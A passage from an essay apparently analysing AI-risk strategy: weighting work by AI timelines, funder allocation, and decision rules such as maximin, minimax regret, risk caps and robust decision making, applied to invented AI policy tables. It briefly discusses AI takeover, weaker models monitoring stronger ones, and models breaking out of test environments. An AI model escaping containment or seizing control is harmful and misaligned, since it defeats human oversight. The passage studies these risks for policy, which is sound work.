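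He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI that arrived within 20 years with AI that arrived 20 to 70 years away. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely, that safety work for later AI would eventually receive 10 times the resources, and that present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI because people could better predict what it would be like. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 10 × 1.5 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable despite being much less likely to be needed.

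The result reversed under the assumption that work on a problem attracts more work, so that raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, and the median answer was that later AI had received three times as much. The ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

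The 2015 probabilities are out of date, and the other estimates were rough even then. Answers about future resources ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, and that range alone would move the first result from about 0.5 to 10. But the two models still show why it is useful to ask whether a project solves part of the problem or brings in other people who will.

Short timelines are also easier to plan for. People know which companies are ahead now, how they train their models and who governs the countries they are in, but much of that could change by 2040.

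Another argument is that takeover is more likely on short timelines. AI would probably improve faster after it automated its own research, leaving people less time to respond. Developers also hope to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works less well if each model is far more capable than the last. On the other hand, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's note on timelines that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align. On short timelines, the first dangerous system is more likely to be trained this way.

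Action doesn't always have more effect in a more dangerous scenario. Suppose a research programme doubles the odds that humanity keeps control. This would raise a 50% chance of success to 67%, but a 1% chance to only about 2%, and a 95% chance to about 97%. The programme therefore has most effect where the outcome is in real doubt, and little where disaster is nearly certain.

### The value of a future without takeover

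Taylor and MacAskill think the usual argument for concentrating on short timelines leaves out several advantages of having more time. Resources would grow. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Researchers would also understand the problem better, since they have analysed some dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years.

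Their more original point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on when advanced AI arrives. To estimate this, they assumed a very good future requires four steps to go well. The table gives the probability each of them assigned to each step, assuming the earlier steps went well, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2035.

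| Step | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't take control of nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reason well about their values and can strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
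| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Taylor is four or five times as optimistic as MacAskill, but both think the future is worth more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, by about 30% on her figures and 55% on his. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.55 points on the 2027 timeline. If 2035 were also four times as likely as 2027, the equivalent reduction would be 5.2 to 6.2 points.

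Both authors rate a 2045 timeline below a 2035 one, mainly because they think China would be more likely to lead in AI by then, and that a Chinese lead would be more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. They call some of these numbers "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked short timelines highest on another day. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, but the method is more useful because it shows that two people who agree about takeover risk can still disagree about leverage.

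### Which timelines suit which work

Some work produces results in months and some takes decades, so no single timeline is best for everyone. Much of the table below follows Taylor and MacAskill's advice.

| Kind of work | Timelines on which it helps most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | Very short | It can change decisions within months |
| Research on takeover by people who are already experts | Short | They don't need years of training |
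| US government policy | Almost any | The United States leads now and may still lead later |
| Grants to reduce takeover risk | Around 2035 | New organisations need time before they can use large sums well |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Medium and long | These countries have more time to become influential in AI |
| Recruiting students or backing junior politicians | Medium and long | They need years to reach important jobs |
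| Improving a future without takeover | Long | People are more likely to have avoided a takeover |

The same reasoning explains the last row. Making a free society wiser or fairer is worth nothing if AI takes over first, so this work has more leverage on timelines where takeover is less likely. A funder and a researcher who agree on every probability could therefore both be right to plan for different decades.

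### Planning for a spread of dates

Dividing the future into "short" and "long" hides a lot, and the most important decisions may not happen when AI passes some technical milestone. Greenblatt has suggested a rough split in which 15% of the importance of these decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. In the newsletter Multiplier, Levin adjusts these shares for leverage by multiplying the share before 2029 by three and the share after 2036 by a third, then rescaling the total to 100%.

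| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. By importance alone, working straight away scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. But with the adjusted shares, working straight away scores higher, at 87 to 60.

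Levin says the multipliers may be completely wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But skipping the degree is better as long as leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is in the following eight years, a threshold well below three. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that the degree makes someone exactly 40% more effective.

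Ord is less willing to favour short timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a narrow range of dates. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gives a 28% chance of its arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that.

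Ord thinks people working on AI risk may be underrating projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving before then at about one in five, which lowers the book's value by about 20%. That is a small reduction if the book was several times better than the author's next best option. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

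The usual reply is that most people should still focus on short timelines because that work is easier to reuse. A team that studies how to control the next generation of models will still have its skills and colleagues if AI takes until 2040, whereas a plan for the politics of 2040 is useless if AI arrives in 2028. Short-timelines work is also more urgent, since people can leave long-timelines work until later.

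This is a good argument for research on specific technical problems. It is much weaker for projects that grow over time. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined by pledging to donate part of their income. The founders couldn't have had the same effect by starting ten years later and working harder. Some work aimed at short timelines also does harm if AI takes longer. For example, people who loudly predict transformative AI by 2028 may be ignored in 2035.

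Ord proposes that people specialise while the field as a whole covers the full range of dates. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave the example of a European project to build advanced AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away. Some people should therefore prepare for the ten-year case even if most focus on the next two years.

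### Playing to your outs

A more extreme approach is to ignore every scenario in which you expect to lose. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two outs from the 40 cards left in their deck. The chance is only 5%, but the player should plan as if they will draw one, because no other plan can win.

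*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) recommends this attitude to people who think AI will probably destroy humanity. Ladish was responding to Yudkowsky, who had suggested, partly as an April Fool's joke, that such people try to help humanity "die with dignity". Ladish thought Yudkowsky's underlying strategy was sound but found the phrase discouraging.

Playing to your outs is consistent with weighing scenarios by leverage, since action has no leverage where humanity is certain to lose. But the card analogy is limited because card players know what is in the deck, while nobody has a complete list of the ways people might survive advanced AI. Ladish acknowledges this, saying that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. He also says that long odds don't justify violent or reckless plans.

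Commenters on his post thought the warning should be much stronger. One objected that people who play only to the outs they have thought of may destroy others without noticing. Suppose an official believes humanity will survive only if a single project builds advanced AI, and that this plan has a 5% chance of working. Merging all the companies then seems to raise the chance of survival from 0% to 5%. But suppose that, unknown to the official, researchers at competing companies had a 20% chance of solving the problem, and the merger halves that chance. The merger has then reduced the chance of survival from 20% to about 15%.

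Another commenter worried about what would happen if a hundred people each played to their own outs. One might try to slow AI down while another helped a careful company get ahead, and their efforts could cancel out. Assumptions of good luck can also compound. Someone who relies on three independent strokes of luck, each with a 10% chance, is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

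Playing to your outs doesn't always favour short timelines. Someone who thinks humanity is nearly certain to lose if AI arrives by 2028 should look for outs in worlds where it takes longer, even if those are less likely.

The approach is safest for private decisions that don't affect anyone else's chances. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* describes a sale of OpenAI shares by its writer, who expects an AI race to end in disaster. The writer sold partly because the money would be useful only if people survive, and in that case the shares would probably be worthless. The post distinguishes this kind of hedging, which is like taking an umbrella on a hike to make rain less unpleasant, from trying to change the odds, as postponing the hike can do. A planner who plans only for worlds where people survive might forget to make those worlds more likely.

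### Why a funder can specialise when a government can't

Suppose again that short timelines have a 20% probability and long timelines 80%. Other funders will spend £50 million on work for short timelines and £950 million on work for long ones. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns, the value of an extra pound is proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the total spending on it. This is 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.004 for short timelines and 0.8 ÷ 950, or about 0.0008, for long ones.

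A funder with £10 million should therefore spend all of it on short timelines, where it does more than four times as much good as it would on long ones. The same applies to any funder with up to £187.5 million. That amount would bring total spending on short timelines to £237.5 million, a quarter of the total for long timelines, and an extra pound would then do equal good in either. A richer funder should split anything above £187.5 million in proportion to the probabilities, with 20p of each extra pound going to short timelines and 80p to long ones.

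Someone who controlled the whole £1 billion should divide it the same way, £200 million to £800 million. Copying the small funder and spending everything on short timelines would be a serious mistake, because the small funder's choice only makes sense if other people are paying for the rest. Separate funders can make the same mistake collectively. If ten funders with £100 million each all notice that short timelines are neglected and don't talk to one another, they will spend another £1 billion there, more than five times the amount needed.

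Governments also differ from funders in that their rules apply in every scenario. If a foundation pays for research on shutting down dangerous models and dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2045, it may have wasted its money, but it hasn't burdened anyone else. A government that licenses developers because AI might be dangerous by 2028 will still be licensing them in 2035 unless someone repeals the law. Similarly, Ord says the White House knew that chip export controls might backfire in the long run, but was focused on shorter timelines.

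Suppose short timelines have a probability of 0.2 and long ones 0.8, and a licensing law would reduce losses by 200 on short timelines but increase them by 60 on long ones. The law's effect is more than three times as large on short timelines, but it does more harm than good in expectation, since (0.2 × 200) − (0.8 × 60) = −8. If having the law expire after three years reduced the added losses on long timelines to 15, the expected benefit would be (0.2 × 200) − (0.8 × 15) = 28. A government can sometimes get most of the benefit of preparing for one scenario while limiting what its rules do in the others.

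None of this means governments should ignore short timelines. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, even though he suspects that people who already work on AI risk concentrate too much on that scenario.

Whether an organisation can specialise depends on what it does, not on whether it is a government. A government agency that gives small research grants can specialise, as a small foundation can. But a foundation that supplies most of a field's money has to consider the whole range of timelines, and so does one that pays for a campaign to pass a law.

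## How to choose without probabilities: worst cases and regret

Comparing policies by expected loss or by leverage requires a probability for each scenario. Some officials won't have probabilities they trust, or their colleagues will reject any figure they propose. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people can't agree on the probabilities, on models of what would happen or on how to value the outcomes. These officials can still compare policies by their worst outcomes, or by how far each might fall short of the best available choice.

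### Maximin

An official who follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented table, that policy is central control, with a worst loss of 600.

All three policies do worst in a takeover attempt. When every policy does worst in the same scenario, maximin gives the same result as single-scenario appraisal, because only the losses in that scenario affect the choice. Central control also does badly in a power seizure, but its loss there, 500, is smaller than its loss in a takeover attempt. Its loss in a power seizure would have to exceed 700, the worst loss under staged rules, for maximin to favour staged rules instead.

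Tokson recommends maximin for AI. He argues that when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can measure that risk precisely, governments should regulate at once instead of waiting for better estimates. He points out that they already do this for pandemics and climate change. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models, as a small first step.

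Tokson also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if officials estimate that the benefits it prevents outweigh the harms. This concession is sensible, but an official who makes that estimate is no longer using maximin, which doesn't count benefits lost outside the worst case. In the invented table, maximin also leads to a much stronger policy than SB 1047.

### When Sunstein accepts maximin

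The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad way to regulate. Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" because it is likely to make people worse off overall. The version of *Maximin* in the Yale Journal on Regulation softened this to "not a good idea". Both versions give four conditions under which the rule is attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
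2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that avoiding them may still be worthwhile in terms of expected value.
3. Regulators can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.
4. The probabilities may have a fat tail, which makes very bad outcomes more likely than usual.

If the worst cases are likely enough or bad enough, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies avoiding them, so the official doesn't need maximin. Maximin matters most under Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein warns that even then, and even with fat tails, avoiding the worst case may be very expensive or may prevent enormous gains. A technology might produce "miracles" as well as disasters, and AI could clearly produce both.

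In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin makes sense when people can't judge the probabilities, care little about doing better than the cautious option, and find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. Sunstein replies that the advice is almost trivial under those conditions. Anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions cost much more.

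He also imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to prevent each one, it might run out of money after the first few and have nothing left to deal with serious harms that were 90% likely.

Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people give up by avoiding it. An official can answer both questions about the invented table without any probabilities. Compared with staged rules, central control reduces the loss by 100 in a takeover attempt, but increases it by 250 in a power seizure and by 35 under ordinary progress. That makes central control a worse choice unless takeover is much more likely than a power seizure. If central control lost only 260 in a power seizure and 30 under ordinary progress, the increases would be 10 and 5, and maximin would look much better.

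Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. But he also thinks strong precautions are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He lists AI as one possible example.

### Other problems with worst cases

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives. There is a 0.001% chance, however, that the trials missed a serious long-term danger and that millions of people will take the drug before anyone finds out. Under maximin, the regulator has to reject the drug.

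He adds that maximin is often no help with catastrophes because no policy rules them out. The invented table doesn't show this difficulty because its takeover losses are averages. Suppose the loss is 1,000 if a takeover attempt succeeds and zero if it fails. The loss of 600 under central control then means that 60% of attempts succeed, compared with 90% under open access and 70% under staged rules. If the official split the column into successful and failed attempts, the worst loss would be 1,000 under every policy, and maximin would rank all three equally. So the official could use maximin to choose central control only because the losses in the table already depended on probabilities.

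Evidence can also fail to change a maximin choice. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 for this reason. *Econometrics for Decision Making*, by the economist Charles Manski (2019), gives a medical example. However well a treatment does in a trial, the result might have been luck, so the worst possibility is still that the treatment is useless. A doctor who follows maximin therefore ignores the trial. Similarly, ten years of reassuring safety tests wouldn't change an official's choice of central control unless the tests ruled out a takeover or changed the losses in the table.

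Supporters of maximin can appeal to the mathematician John Milnor, who derived it from a short list of axioms in 1954. But Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that the derivation works only if the ranges of possible outcomes in different scenarios overlap. If some scenarios are worse than all the others whatever people do, a rule that ignores the bad scenarios also satisfies the axioms. The ranges in the invented table don't overlap. Losses run from 600 to 900 in a takeover attempt, from 150 to 500 in a power seizure and from 10 to 60 under ordinary progress. If those are the full ranges, an official could satisfy Milnor's axioms by looking only at takeover or by leaving it out.

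### Regret

Savage's alternative was to measure how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the scenario that happens. This difference is the policy's regret in that scenario. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

In a takeover attempt, central control has the smallest loss of the three policies, 600, so its regret is 0. Open access has a regret of 900 − 600 = 300, and staged rules have a regret of 700 − 600 = 100.

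In a power seizure, open access has the smallest loss, 150. Regret is therefore 500 − 150 = 350 for central control, 250 − 150 = 100 for staged rules, and 0 for open access.

Under ordinary progress, open access is best again, with a loss of 10. The regrets are 60 − 10 = 50 for central control, 0 for open access and 25 − 10 = 15 for staged rules.

| Policy | AI takeover | Power seizure | Ordinary progress | Largest regret |
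|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 0 | 350 | 50 | 350 |
| Open access | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Staged rules | 100 | 100 | 15 | 100 |

Three reasonable decision rules lead to three different policies from the same nine losses. An official who follows minimax regret chooses staged rules, one who follows maximin chooses central control, and one who minimises expected loss at the table's probabilities chooses open access.

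Regret leaves out any loss that people suffer whichever policy the government picks. Suppose everyone realises that a power seizure would be far worse than they thought, and adds 1,000 to its loss under all three policies. The policies prevent as much harm as before, and the regrets don't change. But power seizure is now the worst case for every policy, so an official who follows maximin switches from central control to open access.

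Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue for minimax regret over maximin. If one scenario is a disaster under every policy, maximin can let a tiny improvement in that scenario outweigh large improvements everywhere else. They also compared the two rules on made-up problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimising expected cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, gave an average of 0.325, so minimax regret did almost as well without using the probabilities. Real policies might not behave like these randomly generated problems.

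### An option that nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others ranks best. Suppose someone proposes an enforced worldwide halt to advanced AI development. The loss would be only 300 in a takeover attempt, because fewer dangerous systems would exist. But it would be 900 in a power seizure, because whoever enforced the halt would have enormous power, and 200 under ordinary progress, because people would go without the benefits of AI.

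The halt becomes the best policy against takeover, so the official measures every regret in that column from 300 instead of 600. The best losses in the other columns are still 150 and 10.

| Policy | AI takeover | Power seizure | Ordinary progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 300 | 350 | 50 | 350 |
| Open access | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Staged rules | 400 | 100 | 15 | 400 |
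| Worldwide halt | 0 | 750 | 190 | 750 |

Central control now has the smallest maximum regret, so the official switches to it from staged rules. The halt has the largest maximum regret and an expected loss of 280, by far the highest. Adding it to the list nevertheless reverses the ranking of central control and staged rules, even though central control is still 100 better than staged rules in a takeover attempt, 250 worse in a power seizure and 35 worse under ordinary progress. Adding the halt doesn't change the choice of an official who follows maximin or minimises expected loss.

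The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. The flaw matters in politics because it lets people manipulate an appraisal. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a policy is the single best in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by inventing a suitable extra option. For example, to get open access chosen from the original three policies, a lobbyist could add an option that loses 900 in a takeover attempt and under ordinary progress but gains 150 in a power seizure. The largest regrets would then be 650 for central control, 300 for open access, 400 for staged rules and 890 for the invented option.

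### Defences of regret

Savage proposed regret partly to escape the pessimism of maximin, and Manski shows that it does so in medical trials. If equal numbers of patients receive each treatment, a doctor who follows minimax regret will usually choose the treatment that did better, as most people would. Manski also values regret as a measure of how much people could lose by not knowing the true state of the world. If a policy's largest regret is small, the policy is close to the best choice whatever happens.

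The economist Amartya Sen answered Chernoff's objection in 1993, arguing that breaking an axiom such as Chernoff's isn't enough to discredit a rule, because people must also look at the context of the decision. Manski also defended the rule in 2011. He argued that the question is whether breaking the axiom makes anyone worse off, and noted that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. This is a fair reply to the claim that the rule is irrational, but it is less helpful to an official who has to explain why a proposal that everyone rejected has changed the government's policy.

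In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye showed that minimax regret follows from eight axioms, including weaker versions of Chernoff's. Under one of them, if an added option isn't better than all the existing ones in at least one scenario, it can't change the decision unless people choose it. A lobbyist therefore can't influence the result with a proposal that is mediocre in every scenario. The worldwide halt affects the result only because it is much better against takeover than the other policies.

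Officials can therefore limit the problem by agreeing on the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets, and leaving out any policy the government couldn't carry out. If no government could enforce a worldwide halt, measuring the other policies against it makes little sense. But if the halt is feasible, it belongs on the list, and officials should report that the choice between central control and staged rules depends on including it.

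Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each policy against the median outcome in a scenario instead of the best one, because a single extreme option has less effect on the median. In the invented table, staged rules win by this measure both with and without the halt. Someone could still move the median by proposing several similar options.

Choosing policies one at a time can also give a different answer from choosing them together. Suppose a government is considering two safety laws. If AI turns out to be safe, each law it passed wastes 3. If AI is dangerous, the loss is 4 for each law it didn't pass. When the government considers each law separately, the largest regret is 3 if it passes the law and 4 if it doesn't, so it should pass both. When it considers them together, the largest regret is 8 with neither law, 4 with one and 6 with both, so it should pass only one, even though the laws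 don't affect each other.

### Hidden probabilities

Phillips-Robins argues that officials can't avoid probabilities, because any choice works like a bet. In the invented table, an official who chooses central control by maximin acts as if the probability of takeover were more than about 42%, while one who chooses staged rules by minimax regret acts as if it were between about 11% and 42%.

But these rules sometimes lead to a choice that no set of probabilities would justify. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios. One option costs 4, 3 and 3, another costs 0, 5 and 2, and the last costs 5, 0 and 0. The first has the smallest worst cost. It also has the smallest worst regret, because the best cost in every scenario is 0 and so each option's regret equals its cost. Yet one of the other two always has a lower expected cost, whatever the probabilities of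 the scenarios. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks reasonable choices should be consistent with some beliefs about the world.

People can also argue about which scenarios to include instead of about their probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe a 2015 report that advised the British government on how much generating capacity the country needed for the winter of 2019–20. The report considered 19 scenarios and used minimax regret to recommend 47.8 gigawatts. Two extreme scenarios alone determined that figure. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme those two scenarios were.

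The same thing happens in the invented table. Each policy's largest regret comes from takeover or power seizure, so the official could delete ordinary progress, which has an 80% probability, without changing the result. Even if the loss from staged rules under ordinary progress rose from 25 to 300, staged rules would still have the smallest maximum regret. Their expected loss would then be 335, about three times that of open access.

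### Regret across a hundred climate models

Economists have used regret to assess climate policy for years. A large-scale example from July 2026 is *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, by Rennels, Errickson and colleagues. They built 100 different models of the future by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the damage from warming.

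For each model, they calculated the best path for cutting carbon dioxide emissions. They then tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 models and recorded how much worse it did than the best path for that model. Finally, they chose the path with the smallest maximum regret. They didn't assign a probability to each model being right, but they still used probabilities within each model to average over uncertain quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

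The minimax-regret path eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path with the highest expected welfare when all 100 models have equal weight, and it reaches net zero nearly 30 years later. Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming ranged from 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending on the model, whereas across all combinations of paths and models it reached as much as 5°C.

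The minimax-regret path is so cautious because emitting too much can be far worse than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount led to about four times as much average regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

However, regret may not explain the whole 30-year difference. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each model is fixed. The two methods should therefore give the same result when applied to the same paths. But only the search for the lowest average regret was limited to the original 100 paths, so some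 of the gap may come from which paths were available.

The study's paths also can't change as people learn more, although real governments could adjust. Both of its models of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same earlier model, so the study may understate how much people would regret cutting too fast.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes maximin as often too cautious and minimax regret as less so. The climate study shows that minimax regret can still be more cautious than an ordinary average. Whether it would favour strict AI policies depends on which mistake does more harm. In the invented table, central control has a regret of 350 if the danger turns out to be a power seizure, and open access has a regret of 300 if it turns out to be takeover. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so the official chooses a policy between central control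 and open access. There is no AI equivalent of the hundred climate models to show whether real losses are so evenly balanced.

### Capping the risk of catastrophe

A compromise is to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, reject every policy that exceeds it, and choose the remaining policy with the lowest expected loss. US agencies already do something similar in cost-effectiveness analysis, which Phillips-Robins describes as setting a target, such as a cut in emissions, and looking for the cheapest way to reach it. Sunstein mentions experiments in which most people made a similar choice when dividing goods, making the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

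Suppose again that a successful takeover causes a loss of 1,000 and a failed attempt causes none. The probability of an attempt is 10%. Under central control, 60% of attempts succeed, so the probability of a successful takeover is 6%. That probability is 9% under open access and 7% under staged rules.

| Highest acceptable risk of takeover | Policies that meet the cap | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All three | Open access |
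| 8% | Central control and staged rules | Staged rules |
| 6.5% | Central control | Central control |
| 5% | None | None |

The official's choice depends on how strict the cap is. If the cap is loose enough, the official minimises expected loss as before. If it is so strict that only the safest policy meets it, the official again judges policies by takeover risk alone. With a 5% cap, the official would have to choose the worldwide halt if it were available, despite its very high expected loss, because its takeover risk is 3%.

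Policymakers could borrow a cap from another industry. British safety regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. If the invented table covers a decade and a takeover would kill everyone, the 6% risk under central control is about 0.6% a year, or 60 times that cap. A cap designed for factories may therefore rule out every available AI policy.

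Another way is to work out how much other loss a stricter cap would add. Excluding takeover, the expected loss is 23 under open access, 45 under staged rules and 98 under central control. Moving from open access to staged rules adds 22 to that loss and lowers the takeover risk by two percentage points, which is worthwhile if the loss from a takeover is at least 22 ÷ 0.02 = 1,100. Moving from staged rules to central control adds another 53 and lowers the risk by one more point, so the loss from a takeover would have to be at least 5,300. An official who sets the cap at 6.5% is treating a takeover as more than five times as bad as the 1,000 assumed here.

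Phillips-Robins objects that any threshold depends on probabilities and should differ between dangers. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He concludes that officials who have the numbers to set a threshold might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. But one advantage of a threshold is that people may be able to agree that a 5% risk of extinction is too high without agreeing on what extinction would cost.

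A cap on takeover alone also lets a policy increase other dangers. If a successful power seizure also counts as a loss of 1,000 and a failed one as no loss, the probability of either disaster is 11% under central control, 10.5% under open access and 9.5% under staged rules. A combined cap of 10% would allow only staged rules, even though central control has the lowest probability of takeover. An official who uses a cap should therefore apply it to the combined probability of all permanent catastrophes.

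The official would still need to estimate whether a policy met the cap, and experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of ten or more. A government could instead limit something it can measure, such as how often a model breaks out of a sealed test environment. That would be easier to enforce, but someone would still have to judge how much to infer from each breakout about the risk of a takeover.

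## How to find policies that hold up across many scenarios

An official who doesn't have probabilities they trust can set a limit on the loss in each scenario and look for a policy that stays within every limit. Such a policy is robust, meaning that it does acceptably across a wide range of scenarios, though it may not be the best in any of them.

### A threshold test

Suppose the official using the invented table will accept a loss of up to 750 in a takeover attempt, 300 in a power seizure and 30 under ordinary progress.

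| Policy | AI takeover (limit 750) | Power seizure (limit 300) | Ordinary progress (limit 30) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 600 | 500, too high | 60, too high | Fails |
| Open access | 900, too high | 150 | 10 | Fails |
| Staged rules | 700 | 250 | 25 | Passes |

Only staged rules pass all three tests. If the official lowers the takeover limit to 650, no policy passes. The official should therefore set the limits before looking at the losses, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose limits that suit a favourite policy.

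If no policy passes, the government has to accept a higher loss somewhere or find a better policy. Adding the package of preparations described earlier to staged rules would reduce the takeover loss only to 675, still above a limit of 650.

### Robust Decision Making

Anyone can do this test by hand with three policies and three scenarios. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from the American research organisation RAND, extends it to thousands of simulated futures.

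Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of an argument about computer simulations of combat, which RAND was using in the early 1980s to advise on weapons. When a British task force set out for the Falkland Islands in 1982, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction. In RDM, analysts run an imperfect model many times with different assumptions and look for those under which a plan fails, rather than using the model to predict what will happen.

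Analysts usually try to agree on a forecast and then choose a policy to suit it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions when uncertainty is deep can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. Robust decision making (RDM) starts with the policy instead, so people who will never agree on a forecast can still work together to find the policy's weaknesses.

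RDM has five steps, and a small version of it works on the invented table.

To frame the decision, officials, analysts and the people affected agree on the goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. Here the options are the three policies, and the goal is an expected loss no more than 20 above that of the best policy. The uncertainties are the probabilities of a takeover attempt and a power seizure, each anywhere from 0% to 30%. The model is the table of losses.

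To simulate many futures, the analyst calculates the expected loss of every policy under each combination of the two probabilities. If each probability moves in steps of five percentage points, there are 7 × 7 = 49 combinations.

**One step is to find the conditions under which each policy fails.** Staged rules miss the goal in eight futures, all of which have a takeover probability of 5% or less and a power seizure probability of 10% or more. Ten of the 49 futures fit that description, so staged rules fail in 80% of the futures it covers. In a real study, a computer searches for short descriptions like this one, a technique called scenario discovery. Analysts then learn from the results which scenario matters most for a policy, instead of picking it in advance.

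**Displaying the tradeoffs.** The table below gives the results for all three policies. A policy's shortfall is its expected loss minus the best policy's.

| Policy | Futures in which it meets the goal | Largest shortfall | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 8 of 49 | 140 | Almost everywhere, unless takeover is fairly likely and a power seizure is not |
| Open access | 35 of 49 | 55 | Where takeover has a probability of 20% or more, especially if a power seizure is unlikely |
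| Staged rules | 41 of 49 | 40.5 | Where takeover is very unlikely and a power seizure is not |

**Revise and repeat.** Since staged rules do badly when a power seizure is the main danger, the government could add a rule that keeps several developers in competition. If the new rule reduced the loss in a power seizure from 250 to 200 and changed nothing else, staged rules would miss the goal in four futures instead of eight.

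Starting from a threshold also reduces how much anyone needs to forecast. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The planners wanted at least a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any year, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would bring the chance below that. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be "too dry" or "wet enough". But "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortage to a ruinous drought. An AI policy can also fail a test by a little or by a lot, so an official should report how badly it fails.

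### Water from the Colorado River

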